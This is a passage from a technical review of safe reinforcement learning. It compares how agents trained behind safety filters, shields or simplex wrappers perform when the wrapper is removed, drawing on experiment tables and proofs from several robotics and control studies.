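| 3D, implicit simplex | 89% | 92% | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit filter | 89% | 89% | 65 | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit filter | 3% | 0% | 727 | 78 |

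In this test, agents trained with the wrapper did worse than agents trained without it. With the explicit filter in two dimensions, agents penalized for interventions still made about 153 violations per episode when the filter was off, compared with 1.2 for agents trained without a filter and penalized for violations.

The sizes of the two penalties may explain much of this, although Hamilton and colleagues did not test the idea and left the effect of penalty size to later work. The agent lost 0.001 points for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. It earned 0.0125 points for every metre it moved closer to the target, so one intervention cancelled 8 cm of progress and one step of speeding cancelled at least 8 m. An agent that triggered the filter 199 times lost only 0.2 points in an episode worth about 2, while an unwrapped agent would have lost more than 15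 for 153 steps of speeding.

The small penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the same penalty of 0.001 points was enough with explicit simplex switching. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the advantage of simplex switching to its late interventions, which let the agent explore more freely and collect more varied data than it does with a filter that starts correcting it before it reaches the boundary.

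Their results also suggest another cause. Agents trained behind explicit simplex switching with the ordinary reward averaged a return of −22.5 in two-dimensional docking with the wrapper on. The return in these tests always includes the speed penalty, and the other terms together can subtract only a few points, so these agents must have broken the speed limit while the wrapper was active. The return is consistent with the agents slightly exceeding the limit on nearly every one of their 242 interventions per episode.

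The paper's list of rewards appears to apply the speed penalty in all training that uses penalties. If so, agents trained behind this wrapper sometimes received the large penalty as well as the small one, and would have learned the rule partly from real violations. By contrast, the agents trained with penalties behind the explicit filter ended with a return of about 1.8 with the wrapper on. By then the filter was keeping them within the limit, so only the small penalty could still discourage the actions they proposed.

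From these runs, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the most effective method was to train without a wrapper and penalize violations. If the agent must also be safe during training, they recommend using a wrapper and penalizing interventions. They found that explicit simplex switching was the best wrapper for producing agents that can do without one, and that a well-designed reward was generally more important than safe exploration.

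### A game in which the shield did make agents worse

The docking agents with the ordinary reward had no reason to learn the speed limit, so training with a wrapper could do little to stop them learning it. The result may differ when an agent without a wrapper is penalized for its mistakes. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports all four combinations of training and testing with and without a shield, on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield blocks the corridors where the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps is too high.

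The agents received 100 points for winning and lost 100 for losing, so an unshielded agent could learn from its collisions. They earned little for apples, which encouraged them to take risks and cut off the opponent. Könighofer and colleagues also tested "informed" shields, which subtract 100 points for each move they block. This is equivalent to an intervention penalty as large as the penalty for losing the game. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without one.

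| Training method | Games won, shield off | Games won, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally, and the differences of 10 or 20 wins in 1,000 games could easily be chance. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. The three agents that had trained with a shield won between 143 and 208 fewer games when the researchers removed it, while the unshielded agent won 43 fewer. This is much better evidence that a wrapper caused the dependence than the gap in the docking task, because the agents without a shield did learn to avoid collisions.

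The main weakness is that the table appears to describe one trained agent per method, so a lucky or unlucky seed could explain part of the difference. However, Könighofer and colleagues found the same order with a second kind of agent, rewarded for eating apples but not for cutting off the opponent. They paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without the shield. The agent trained without a shield had the fewest collisions. Penalties for blocked moves reduced collisions considerably when the shield was strict, but not when it was permissive.

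Agents learned less from a penalty of 100 points for each blocked move than from real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because shielded agents are penalized for moves that could lead to a collision several steps later, while unshielded agents are penalized for the move that causes the collision. The link between a blocked move and the danger may therefore be harder to learn. They conclude that agents trained with a shield should also operate with one.

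During training, every agent with a shield had earned more than the agent without one. Ranking the agents by their training curves alone would have given the opposite order from the test without the shield.

### A repeat with teams of robots

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin found an even larger effect in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (November 2026). They trained small simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting each other or the obstacles. In their hardest training task, three robots start on a circle, and each must reach the opposite side past four obstacles in the middle. The policy commands accelerations, and a CBF filter corrects the actions of all three robots together. The training data contained no collisions.

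When the researchers removed the filter, robots that had trained with SAC collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, averaged over three seeds with 100 episodes each. They all still reached their goals, so the policy would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successes. The training reward included a penalty of 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot, but the filter prevented collisions, so the penalty never applied.

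These figures come from a comparison in which all the robots trained with the filter, so they don't include the agents trained without one that the docking results show to be necessary. In the same study, robots that trained behind the same filter with implicit Q-learning (IQL) collided in only 8.0 per cent of episodes when it was switched off. IQL estimates values only for actions in the recorded data, which were the filter's safe actions. SAC also relies on estimates for proposed actions that the filter never let the robots execute. Because the scenes and the filter were the same, the difference suggests that much of the problem lay in how SAC learned from the filtered data. Even CBF-RL, a method designed to let policies run without a filter, had collisions in 23 to 67 per cent of episodes with three robots and the same kind of dynamics.

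IQL's low collision rate did not hold in more crowded conditions. When Gadipudi and colleagues ran the same policies, without further training, on 16 robots in an arena with two obstacles, both the IQL and the SAC robots collided in every episode. The training data contained no near-collisions in a crowd, so the policies had not learned how to handle them. A wrapper-off test with three robots would have given the IQL policy a fairly good result but would have been a poor guide to its behaviour with 16. The test therefore has to include the conditions in which the wrapper might fail.

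### A study that left out two of the four runs

Many comparisons test each agent only in the conditions it trained in. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect its surface. The agent controls the spacecraft's movement and orientation. A minimal-change filter enforces nine kinds of constraint at once, including a speed limit, a safe distance, a ban on pointing the sensor at the Sun, and limits on temperature and battery charge.

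Dunlap and colleagues trained ten agents with the filter and ten without it for 5 million steps each, and tested all of them on the same 100 cases. Both groups completed the inspection. The agents with the filter broke at least one constraint on 0.2 per cent of steps, and the agents without it on 4.7 per cent. Most of those violations were of the speed limit, which they explain is very restrictive and doesn't help with the task. As in docking, the unwrapped agents mostly learned to obey the rules that their reward or task supported and ignored the one that only slowed them down.

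The agents trained with the filter always had it on in the final tests, so the 0.2 per cent figure describes the agent and the filter together. These agents learned from their proposed actions and received no penalty when the filter intervened, and both conditions favour dependence. They also used about 46 per cent more fuel than the agents without a filter (15.9 against 10.9 m/s of total speed change). Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the extra control needed to avoid unsafe states. Without tests of these agents with the filter off, nobody can tell how much of the extra fuel went on the filter's corrections and how much on habits the policy learned while training with it.

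Agents with the filter broke a limit of 5 m/s along an axis on roughly 0.07 per cent of steps, while agents without a filter never did. The agents with the filter almost never broke a second limit, which depends on distance and allows a speed of 5 m/s only beyond about 620 m. In at least one test episode, then, the spacecraft must have been more than 600 m from its target, although it had started within 100 m. The filter kept it inside the 800 m boundary. A run without the filter would have shown whether the policy was heading back or flying out of bounds.

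Another design that leaves this open is to compare whole systems with and without the wrapper. *Learning When to Act* (2026) does this for a controller that also decides how long to wait before its next command. Policies with a wrapper needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than policies without one. The paper credits the wrapper with both shaping the policy during training and protecting it in operation. The comparison measures these two effects together, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy that trained with a wrapper suddenly loses it, which is what an engineer worried about wrapper failure needs to know.

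### What intervention counts can and cannot replace

Counting interventions is easier than testing with the wrapper off, because it needs no unprotected runs and engineers can do it on the real machine. The count is most reliable when it is zero and the wrapper enforces exactly the rule that matters. For example, the PPO pendulum agents that needed no interventions never dropped the pendulum when the wrapper was off.

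A policy that triggers many interventions isn't necessarily unsafe. Hamilton and colleagues tested PPO agents on two-dimensional docking after training them without a wrapper and with a penalty for violations. The agents triggered the explicit minimal-change filter about 135 times per episode, but made only 1.2 violations with the filter off. The filter intervenes so often because it also corrects many safe actions. Similarly, the filter that keeps half the vehicle's margin orders braking when the vehicle could coast for another second and still have 2 m to spare.

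The size of the corrections isn't a reliable measure of how safe an agent is without the filter either. The average correction for those safe docking agents was 0.24, on a scale where full thrust along one axis is 1. For agents that had trained behind the filter with an intervention penalty, the average was 0.27, with 199 interventions per episode. With the filter off, the second group made 153 violations per episode, more than 100 times as many as the first.

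An extreme case occurred in three-dimensional docking with the implicit filter. Agents that had trained without a wrapper and were penalised for violations docked in 80 per cent of attempts without the filter but only 3 per cent with it, because the filter overrode them at every step. Three other groups, which had trained behind the filter in different ways, had the same average return and episode length to four decimal places when the filter was on, because it controlled the spacecraft regardless of what the agents proposed. A high intervention count can therefore also be a sign that the wrapper is badly designed. Similarly, in one variant of the pendulum task in *Learning When to Act*, the wrapper intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the result was no better than a standard textbook controller.

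A low intervention count can also make an unsafe agent look almost perfect. SAC agents that trained without a wrapper and were penalized for violations triggered the explicit simplex wrapper in three-dimensional docking only 0.6 times per episode, but made about 30 violations when it was off. Their average return was −3.1 in both cases. Preventing the violations would have removed the penalties and raised the return, so the agents were presumably exceeding the speed limit just as often with the wrapper on, while the monitor rarely intervened.

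Gadipudi and colleagues used a measure that avoids some of these difficulties. They calculated how far each action fell short of the CBF condition, which requires only a formula and no solver. They did this for the states the robots visited when running without the filter and for a set of states built to contain many near-collisions. On the states from the unfiltered runs, a CBF-RL policy fell short by an average of 0.04 m/s, slightly less than the 0.05 m/s of a policy that had learned to imitate the filter. Yet the CBF-RL policy collided in 22 per cent of episodes and the imitating policy in 0.7 per cent.

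The two policies differed on near-collision states, where the CBF-RL policy fell short by 0.81 m/s and the other still by only 0.05 m/s. Across 21 policies that commanded velocities, ranking by this measure on near-collision states agreed closely with ranking by collision rate (correlation 0.88). The comparison between the two policies is rough because they trained with different numbers of robots and the CBF-RL figures come from a single seed. Most steps of an ordinary run are far from danger, so an average over all of them can hide bad decisions on the few that matter. An engineer who wants to know how a policy would behave without its wrapper learns more by starting some test runs close to the boundary.

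## Training the agent to be safe without the wrapper

The simulated robots that collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes without their filter had never collided during training. A method for training an agent to be safe without its wrapper has to make up for that missing experience. Some methods penalise the agent each time the wrapper corrects it, or let it make a few mistakes. Others work out what a blocked action would have done, or what the wrapper would do in a situation the agent has never encountered.

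### A filter and a penalty together

Yang and colleagues keep the filter on throughout training and add a reward that turns negative whenever the filter steps in. For a robot that proposes a velocity p, the extra reward is

min(n·p − b, 0) + exp(−‖p − v‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the executed velocity and n·p ≥ b is the filter's condition, as before. Both parts are zero for a safe proposal. The first part is the amount by which an unsafe proposal misses the condition. The second falls towards −1 as the correction grows, and σ sets how fast it falls.

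If the robot is 2 m from a wall and proposes to approach at 3 m/s when the filter allows 1 m/s, it misses the condition by 2, so the first part of the reward is −2. With σ = 0.5, the value in their navigation task, the second part is almost exactly −1. The task multiplies the total of −3 by 100, so the agent loses 300 points for the proposal, while a step at full speed towards the goal earns 20. It loses about 35 points even for a proposal that is only 0.2 m/s too fast. In the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, the penalty for an intervention was no larger than the reward for moving 8 cm. The first part of the reward also keeps its full slope up to the edge of the safe range, where a squared penalty is almost flat.

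Yang and colleagues tested the method in a flat simulated world with randomly placed obstacles, starting points and goals. They trained four policies: one with both the filter and the extra reward, one with only the filter, one with only the extra reward, and one with neither. They then ran the policies in more than 1,000 random scenes and counted a collision with an obstacle or a wall as a failure.

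| Training method | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone was almost perfect as long as the filter stayed on. Without it, the policy did worse than one trained with no protection. The ordinary reward in this task subtracts a point for each collision, so the unprotected agent could learn from its crashes, but the filtered agent never crashed during training.

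When the reward already taught safety, training with the filter as well added very little to the policy's success without it. The policy trained with both succeeded in 92.7 per cent of scenes and the policy trained with the reward alone in 91.9 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. The filter did prevent violations during training and, according to Yang and colleagues, sped up learning. The gap in success was larger when they trained the policies with random disturbances to the robot's velocity. Without the filter, the policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of scenes, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the reward alone. The choice of test scenes would not explain a gap that large, but the figures appear to come from one trained policy per method, so a lucky seed could.

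Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the machine without a filter. In one test, the robot received commands that would have led it into obstacles. It located them with a camera and changed its velocity to go round them. For stairs, h was the distance from the toe to the next riser. The robot climbed steps with 14 cm risers using only its joint and balance sensors. On 30 cm steps, it caught its feet and stumbled under a policy trained with neither the filter nor the reward, but climbed up and down under the new policy. These tests are good evidence that the behaviour carries over from simulation to a real robot. However, Yang and colleagues report no failure rates for them, and they compare the new policy only with one that had neither the filter nor the reward, so the contribution of each is unknown.

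The method has trouble in crowded scenes. Gadipudi and colleagues gave their simulated robots the same kind of reward. It worked well with one robot and four obstacles, where the robot sensed only its surroundings, commanded accelerations, and collided in 2.7 per cent of episodes without the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, the collision rate was 44.0 per cent, and only 11.4 per cent of the robots reached their goals. Robots trained with the same algorithm but without the extra reward collided in nearly every episode but always reached their goals. Turning the filter back on did not help the robots trained with the reward reach their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the reward penalises approaching any obstacle or robot too fast, and every route through a crowded crossing comes close to one.

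Their version may understate how well the method works. They chose the reward weight by trying three values with one seed each, and the largest gave the fewest collisions, so a larger one might have given fewer still. They also used SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO.

### Fading the shield out

An engineer can let some unsafe actions through so that the agent learns from real consequences, and not only from penalties for corrections. Carr, Junges and colleagues did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), using six small grid worlds in which the agent cannot see the whole situation. In one, it must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The shield removes every action that could lead into a trap or a dead end. To build it, the engineer needs to know which moves are possible but not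 how likely they are.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm. The shield was always on for the first 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or faded it out by applying it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When p is 0.9, one unsafe choice in ten goes ahead and the agent receives the negative reward for whatever follows. With fading, the agent therefore gets its first penalties while the shield still blocks nearly all of its unsafe choices.

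The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds. Each episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts after training also appear to be out of 5,000 episodes.

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

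After the sudden switch-off, agents broke a rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 episodes, which isn't much better than the 63 per cent rate for agents that never had a shield. Carr and colleagues put this down to reliance on the shield. They say the agents remembered some good decisions but still had to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Agents whose shield faded out broke a rule 27 times in total and earned about as much reward as agents that kept it.

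On a real machine, those 27 violations would be accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for overly cautious shields, where breaking a rule is regrettable but not dangerous. It also makes sense in a simulator, where accidents do no harm.

The agents still had some outside help from a state estimator, a program that uses the same model of the world to list an agent's possible positions. Carr and colleagues point out that a policy trained with the estimator cannot run without it. The averages may also hide differences between the worlds. In at least one, a game of evading a faster robot, the shield rarely blocked anything, so losing it mattered little.

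### Copying the filter where collisions are close

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid accidents by computing what the filter would do in dangerous states that the robots never enter. Their practical reason for removing the filter was computing time. Correcting the commands of 20 robots together takes the filter 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time between commands, while a policy that runs on each robot separately takes 0.6 milliseconds.

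The policy learns in two ways. In the first, implicit Q-learning (IQL) evaluates only the executed actions, which avoids action aliasing. The policy learns to imitate these actions, giving more weight to the better ones and up to six times more to those the filter changed.

The second way supplies the missing states. At each update, the program assembles 256 situations. About 40 per cent are artificial, with robots placed within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes to the robots' positions and velocities. In each situation, a simple controller that steers towards the goal proposes an action and the filter corrects it. The policy then learns to output the corrected action. The robots never execute any of these actions, so the training remains free of collisions.

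Gadipudi and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time to see which mattered. All the policies in the table trained with three robots and four obstacles, then ran without the filter or further training in a scene with 16 robots and two obstacles. The figures are averages over three seeds with 100 episodes each.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
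|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Copying the filter only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and copying | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and copying | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Copying the filtered controller accounts for most of the improvement. It eliminated collisions among three robots even with SAC, which had failed almost every time by itself. The choice between SAC and IQL mattered less, and only in the crowded scene. Copying alone gave the fewest collisions there, but the robots reached fewer goals because a policy that only imitates the controller is not trained to improve on it.

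The complete method, with robots that sense only their surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. The episodes had one or three robots, two or four obstacles, and either velocity or acceleration commands. Robots that could observe the whole scene collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the hardest setting because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. The robots with local sensing waited instead, and missed a few per cent of their goals as a result.

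Gadipudi and colleagues also tried four weights, from 10 to 100, for the copying part of the training. With three robots, there were no collisions at any weight. With 16 robots, the collision rate was 36.0 per cent at the lowest weight and 1.3 per cent at the highest.

They also flew the policies on Crazyflie drones without any filter, using cameras in the room to track positions. In 17 of 18 flights, with three or five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a tight opening between obstacles because the policy steered them towards each other, not because they failed to follow its commands.

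### A bound on how far the bare policy can stray

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how unsafe the policy can become without its filter. The proof uses the shortfall, the amount by which an action misses the CBF condition. For robots that command velocities, and distances like those between robots and obstacles, each step of length Δt satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(current state) − Δt · e,

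where e is the shortfall at that step. The first term pulls h back towards zero whenever it is negative, so errors do not pile up. If the shortfall never exceeds some value E, then h never falls below −E/α, however long the robot runs.

The filter keeps a margin around each obstacle, and a robot hits the obstacle only if it crosses the whole margin. In these experiments α is 3 per second and the margin is 7.5 cm, so the robot avoids a collision as long as it approaches less than 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 m/s faster than the filter's condition allows. If it always exceeded the allowed speed by 0.15 m/s, it would end up at most 5 cm inside the margin.

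The link to training is simple. If the filter's answer meets the condition, a policy that differs from that answer by a small amount can miss the condition only by a similar amount. Training makes the difference small, but only in the states it uses. The bound therefore needs a coverage assumption, which states that no set of situations turns up in operation more than C times as often as it did among the training states. Under this assumption, the chance that a robot is in collision with a given obstacle at any one step is at most

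C · (mean squared shortfall on the training states) / (α · margin)².

Gadipudi and colleagues checked the steps of this argument on 75 trained policies and found no exceptions, but the resulting bound can be too loose to use. For one group of policies, the typical shortfall on the training states was 0.05 m/s, and C was at most 0.83 for obstacles. The bound on collision probability is then up to roughly 4 per cent per step. Summed over an episode, which can last 1,000 steps, it is far above 100 per cent. The policies collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes.

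The assumption also failed when the same policies ran with 16 robots. Their training loss was unchanged, but their typical shortfall in operation rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, and the robots collided in 16.3 per cent of episodes. An engineer can check whether the training states cover a new situation by measuring the shortfall there, but this requires first running the robots in it without the filter.

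For robots that command accelerations, including the drones, the bound has an extra term for the time between commands. That term can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests for these robots.

### Learning from the action the wrapper blocked

If a simulator is available while the machine runs, the agent can learn from unsafe actions that the machine never carries out. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds this to simplex switching. Whenever the backup takes over, a separate module simulates one step of the rejected action and records the result with a large penalty. For the vehicle 10 m from the wall, the machine brakes, but the record contains an acceleration of 2 m/s², a next state 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, and the penalty.

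The module keeps comparing and retraining while the backup is in control. The neural controller regains control when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another takeover soon, or when the machine is far enough from the boundary. This design keeps the wrapper in place, but Phan and colleagues also tested the controllers without it.

Phan and colleagues first compared ways of training a controller for the inverted pendulum, using two algorithms and a million time steps for each. One method recorded the backup's action whenever it replaced an unsafe one. Another recorded the unsafe proposal with a penalty, used safe actions to bring the pendulum to a safe stop, and then ended the episode. They then tested each controller from 1,000 starting points and stopped a run as soon as the controller proposed an action the monitor would block.

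Controllers that had learned from the backup's actions failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 of the 500 steps, while those that had learned from penalised proposals completed all 1,000. The result was the same when random safe actions replaced the unsafe ones. This fits the 2022 pendulum results, in which agents that learned from executed actions dropped the pendulum once the wrapper was off. The comparison changes both the recorded action and the ending of the episode, so it cannot separate their effects. It also counts proposals that the monitor would have blocked, and some of those might not have ended in a fall.

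In the second experiment, Phan and colleagues retrained the controller of a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. After 5 million steps of initial training, the controller ran with the wrapper from 10,000 starting points. The backup took over in 456 runs, and the controller received about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the controller without the wrapper, using the same 1,000 starting points in each test.

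| Retraining updates | Runs with an action the backup could not recover from | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates improved the controller more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training did. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on situations the machine actually gets into. The improvement was even clearer in a third task, an artificial pancreas that doses insulin for a simulated patient. The researchers deliberately undertrained the first controller, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

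This training depends on an accurate simulator. In these experiments, the same equations produced both the simulated step and the real step, so the recorded consequences were exactly right. On a real rover with worn brakes, the controller would learn to avoid the actions that are dangerous in the model, which may not be the ones that are dangerous on the rover.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also considers this choice and prefers to record the backup's action during retraining, because that needs no simulation and no model of the machine. This need not contradict the pendulum result, because the paper's controller has already completed its initial training and retraining begins with the stored samples from that stage, so it learns from more than the backup's actions. An engineer could still test whether the controller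 forgets what it learned about unsafe actions as new samples replace the old ones.

### Ending the episode at the first intervention

Phan and colleagues ended an episode whenever the agent proposed an unsafe action. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, develop this idea into SAILR, a method with a proof. When SAILR intervenes, a backup policy takes over and guides the machine to safety, but the agent learns nothing from that part. Its training treats the intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. Each ordinary step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned and also receives the penalty.

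This stops an agent from profiting from an override despite the penalty, because the agent can gain nothing afterward. The best policy for this altered task therefore never triggers an override, as long as every state has at least one action that the rule allows.

The rule for intervening can be learned from data. It needs an estimate Q(s,a) of the risk of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup then takes over. SAILR intervenes when this risk exceeds the risk of handing over to the backup immediately by more than a threshold η. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, braking immediately is safe and accelerating at 2 m/s² leads to a crash, so the rule intervenes. At 5 m and 6 m/s, the vehicle hits the wall whatever the agent does, so the two risks are about the same and the rule does not intervene. A rule based only on the risk of the action would intervene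 constantly in such states without improving safety.

Wagener and colleagues prove that once training is over and the intervention rule is gone, the risk of the trained policy is at most

(estimated risk of the backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where σ measures the error in the estimate of the risk, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible one in the altered task. The risk is a discounted probability, so accidents far in the future count for less. The result does not depend on the learning algorithm, and it makes almost no assumptions about the environment.

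The difficulty lies in ε, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 points. A policy that scores 99 when the best one scores 100 has an ε of 1, which pushes the bound on the probability above 1 and makes it uninformative. To keep this term below one percentage point, the policy has to come within 0.01 points of the best. A larger penalty helps, because the proof divides ε by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100 points, a shortfall of one point adds only one percentage point to the bound. But the larger penalty also weakens the guarantee on performance, because the loss the proof allows rises from 101 to 200 times the probability that the best policy would have triggered an intervention. And for most tasks nobody knows the best possible return, so nobody can calculate ε.

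Wagener and colleagues also tested SAILR on simulated robotics tasks, with PPO as the learning algorithm. They report that it led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard methods and produced policies that could run safely without the intervention rule.

### Safe imitation

A policy can also learn by copying an expert, which again raises the question of whether it can learn a filter's corrections. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), Cao and Borrelli train a network to drive a simulated racing car by copying an optimising controller that plans ahead. Without a safety filter, the controller was fast but broke the track limits or lost its heading in 31 of 120 test runs. With the filter, it had no violations and was slightly slower.

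Networks trained to copy the filtered expert still broke a limit in 24 of 360 runs without a filter (6.7 per cent), compared with 15.3 per cent for networks that copied the unfiltered expert. Perfectly safe examples were not enough to make a safe policy, because a network that copies them imperfectly can still make an unsafe mistake.

Adding a squared penalty for unsafe outputs does not fully solve this. The penalty has no slope at the edge of the safe range, but the pull towards the expert continues there, so the two balance slightly outside the range. A larger penalty weight moves the balance point closer to the edge but makes training less stable.

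Cao and Borrelli train the network to imitate the expert and to act safely in separate steps. The network takes one step towards the expert's actions, then several safety steps towards the filter's corrected version of its own actions. The filter recalculates the correction before each safety step. The number of safety steps grows slowly during training, up to eight. The table compares the results without a filter. Its third row uses the penalty weight that gave the best results.

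| Training method | Runs with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copy the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Copy the expert, with a penalty | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternate copying and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The new method was as fast as plain copying and broke the limits about a fifteenth as often. Four of its six training runs had no violations in 120 tests each, and the other two had five and two.

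Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the method brings the network's actions into the safe range on the training states. They also show that those conditions do not hold in the racing task, where the filter changes only about 7 per cent of the actions and most of the effect of each safety step lands on states that needed no correction. The improvement seems to come from the data. During training, the expert labels the states that the learning network itself visits, so a safer network collects different examples. New networks that only copied the expert broke a limit in 13 of 360 runs when their data came from a training run with safety steps, compared with 110 of 360 when it came from one without them.

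### What replaces the wrapper's guarantee

Without the wrapper, any guarantee has to be about the policy itself, and each of the proofs above depends on a condition that engineers usually cannot confirm in advance. Gadipudi and colleagues' bound holds only if the training states cover the states the robots will meet. SAILR's guarantee requires a policy that is very close to optimal. The racing result applies to the training states, and only under conditions that the racing task did not meet.

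One part of the bound for robots, the shortfall, is easier to check because a robot can calculate its own as it moves. The proof rules out hitting obstacles as long as the shortfall stays below 0.225 m/s near them. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor the shortfall to decide where the policy needs more training. A robot that does this still has a monitor on board, but no override.

The remaining evidence consists of test counts. If a policy completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For the robots that had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, that limit is one collision in 600 episodes if the six settings are pooled. Each setting alone had 300 episodes, which allows for a rate of up to 1 per cent. An episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so the 1,800 episodes total no more than 25 hours, which is consistent with a true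 rate of one collision every eight hours. The episodes were crowded crossings, which are harder than typical operation, but this limit is still very far from civil aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For the drones, one contact in 18 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 27 per cent.

A failure count also applies only to the conditions tested, and several of these policies were still safer with the wrapper on. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained with both the filter and the reward failed in 7.3 per cent of scenes without the filter and 1.0 per cent with it. Cao and Borrelli designed their method to work without a filter, but they still call a run-time filter "a sensible fallback".

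## Deciding whether to keep the wrapper in operation

An engineer whose agent depends on its wrapper does not have to retrain the agent. If the wrapper stays on whenever the machine runs, the machine never carries out the agent's unsafe proposals, and the dependence does no harm. Whether this is a reasonable plan depends on how much the wrapper reduces performance and how often it fails.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

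*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* supports keeping the wrapper in operation. It proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never chooses an unsafe action.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts inside the largest possible safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Safety requires that the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state be exactly zero.

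The proof uses the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state as the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. In the filtered environment the equation is

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

and for an agent that may choose only safe actions it is

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

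In both equations, s′ is the state that follows the executed action. A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so as a ranges over all possible actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. For the vehicle 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the proposals range from −2 to 2 m/s² and the filter's outputs from −2 to 0.74 m/s², which is the whole safe range. The two maxima are over the same numbers, so the equations are the same. Such an equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so the best values are equal in every safe state.

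The result also covers policies that fall short of the exact optimum, which training rarely reaches. Running a policy in the filtered environment produces the same states and rewards as executing its filtered actions on the machine, so a policy within ε of the best return in training is also within ε of the best safe policy's return in service, provided the filter stays in place.

The guarantee covers only the executed actions, so it gives no reason to expect the policy to be safe without the filter. The paper's experiments did not test its policies with the filter off.

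Those experiments used a small two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives around a circle, also inside a wall. Exact methods for computing the largest safe set stop working beyond about six state variables, and the car's observations have 40 or more. The researchers instead trained a backup policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them.

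The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter is an implicit monitor that simulates up to 100 steps of the backup policy and approves a proposal only if the car comes almost to a stop without breaking a rule. Over five training runs per method, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods: SAC with episodes that ended at each violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

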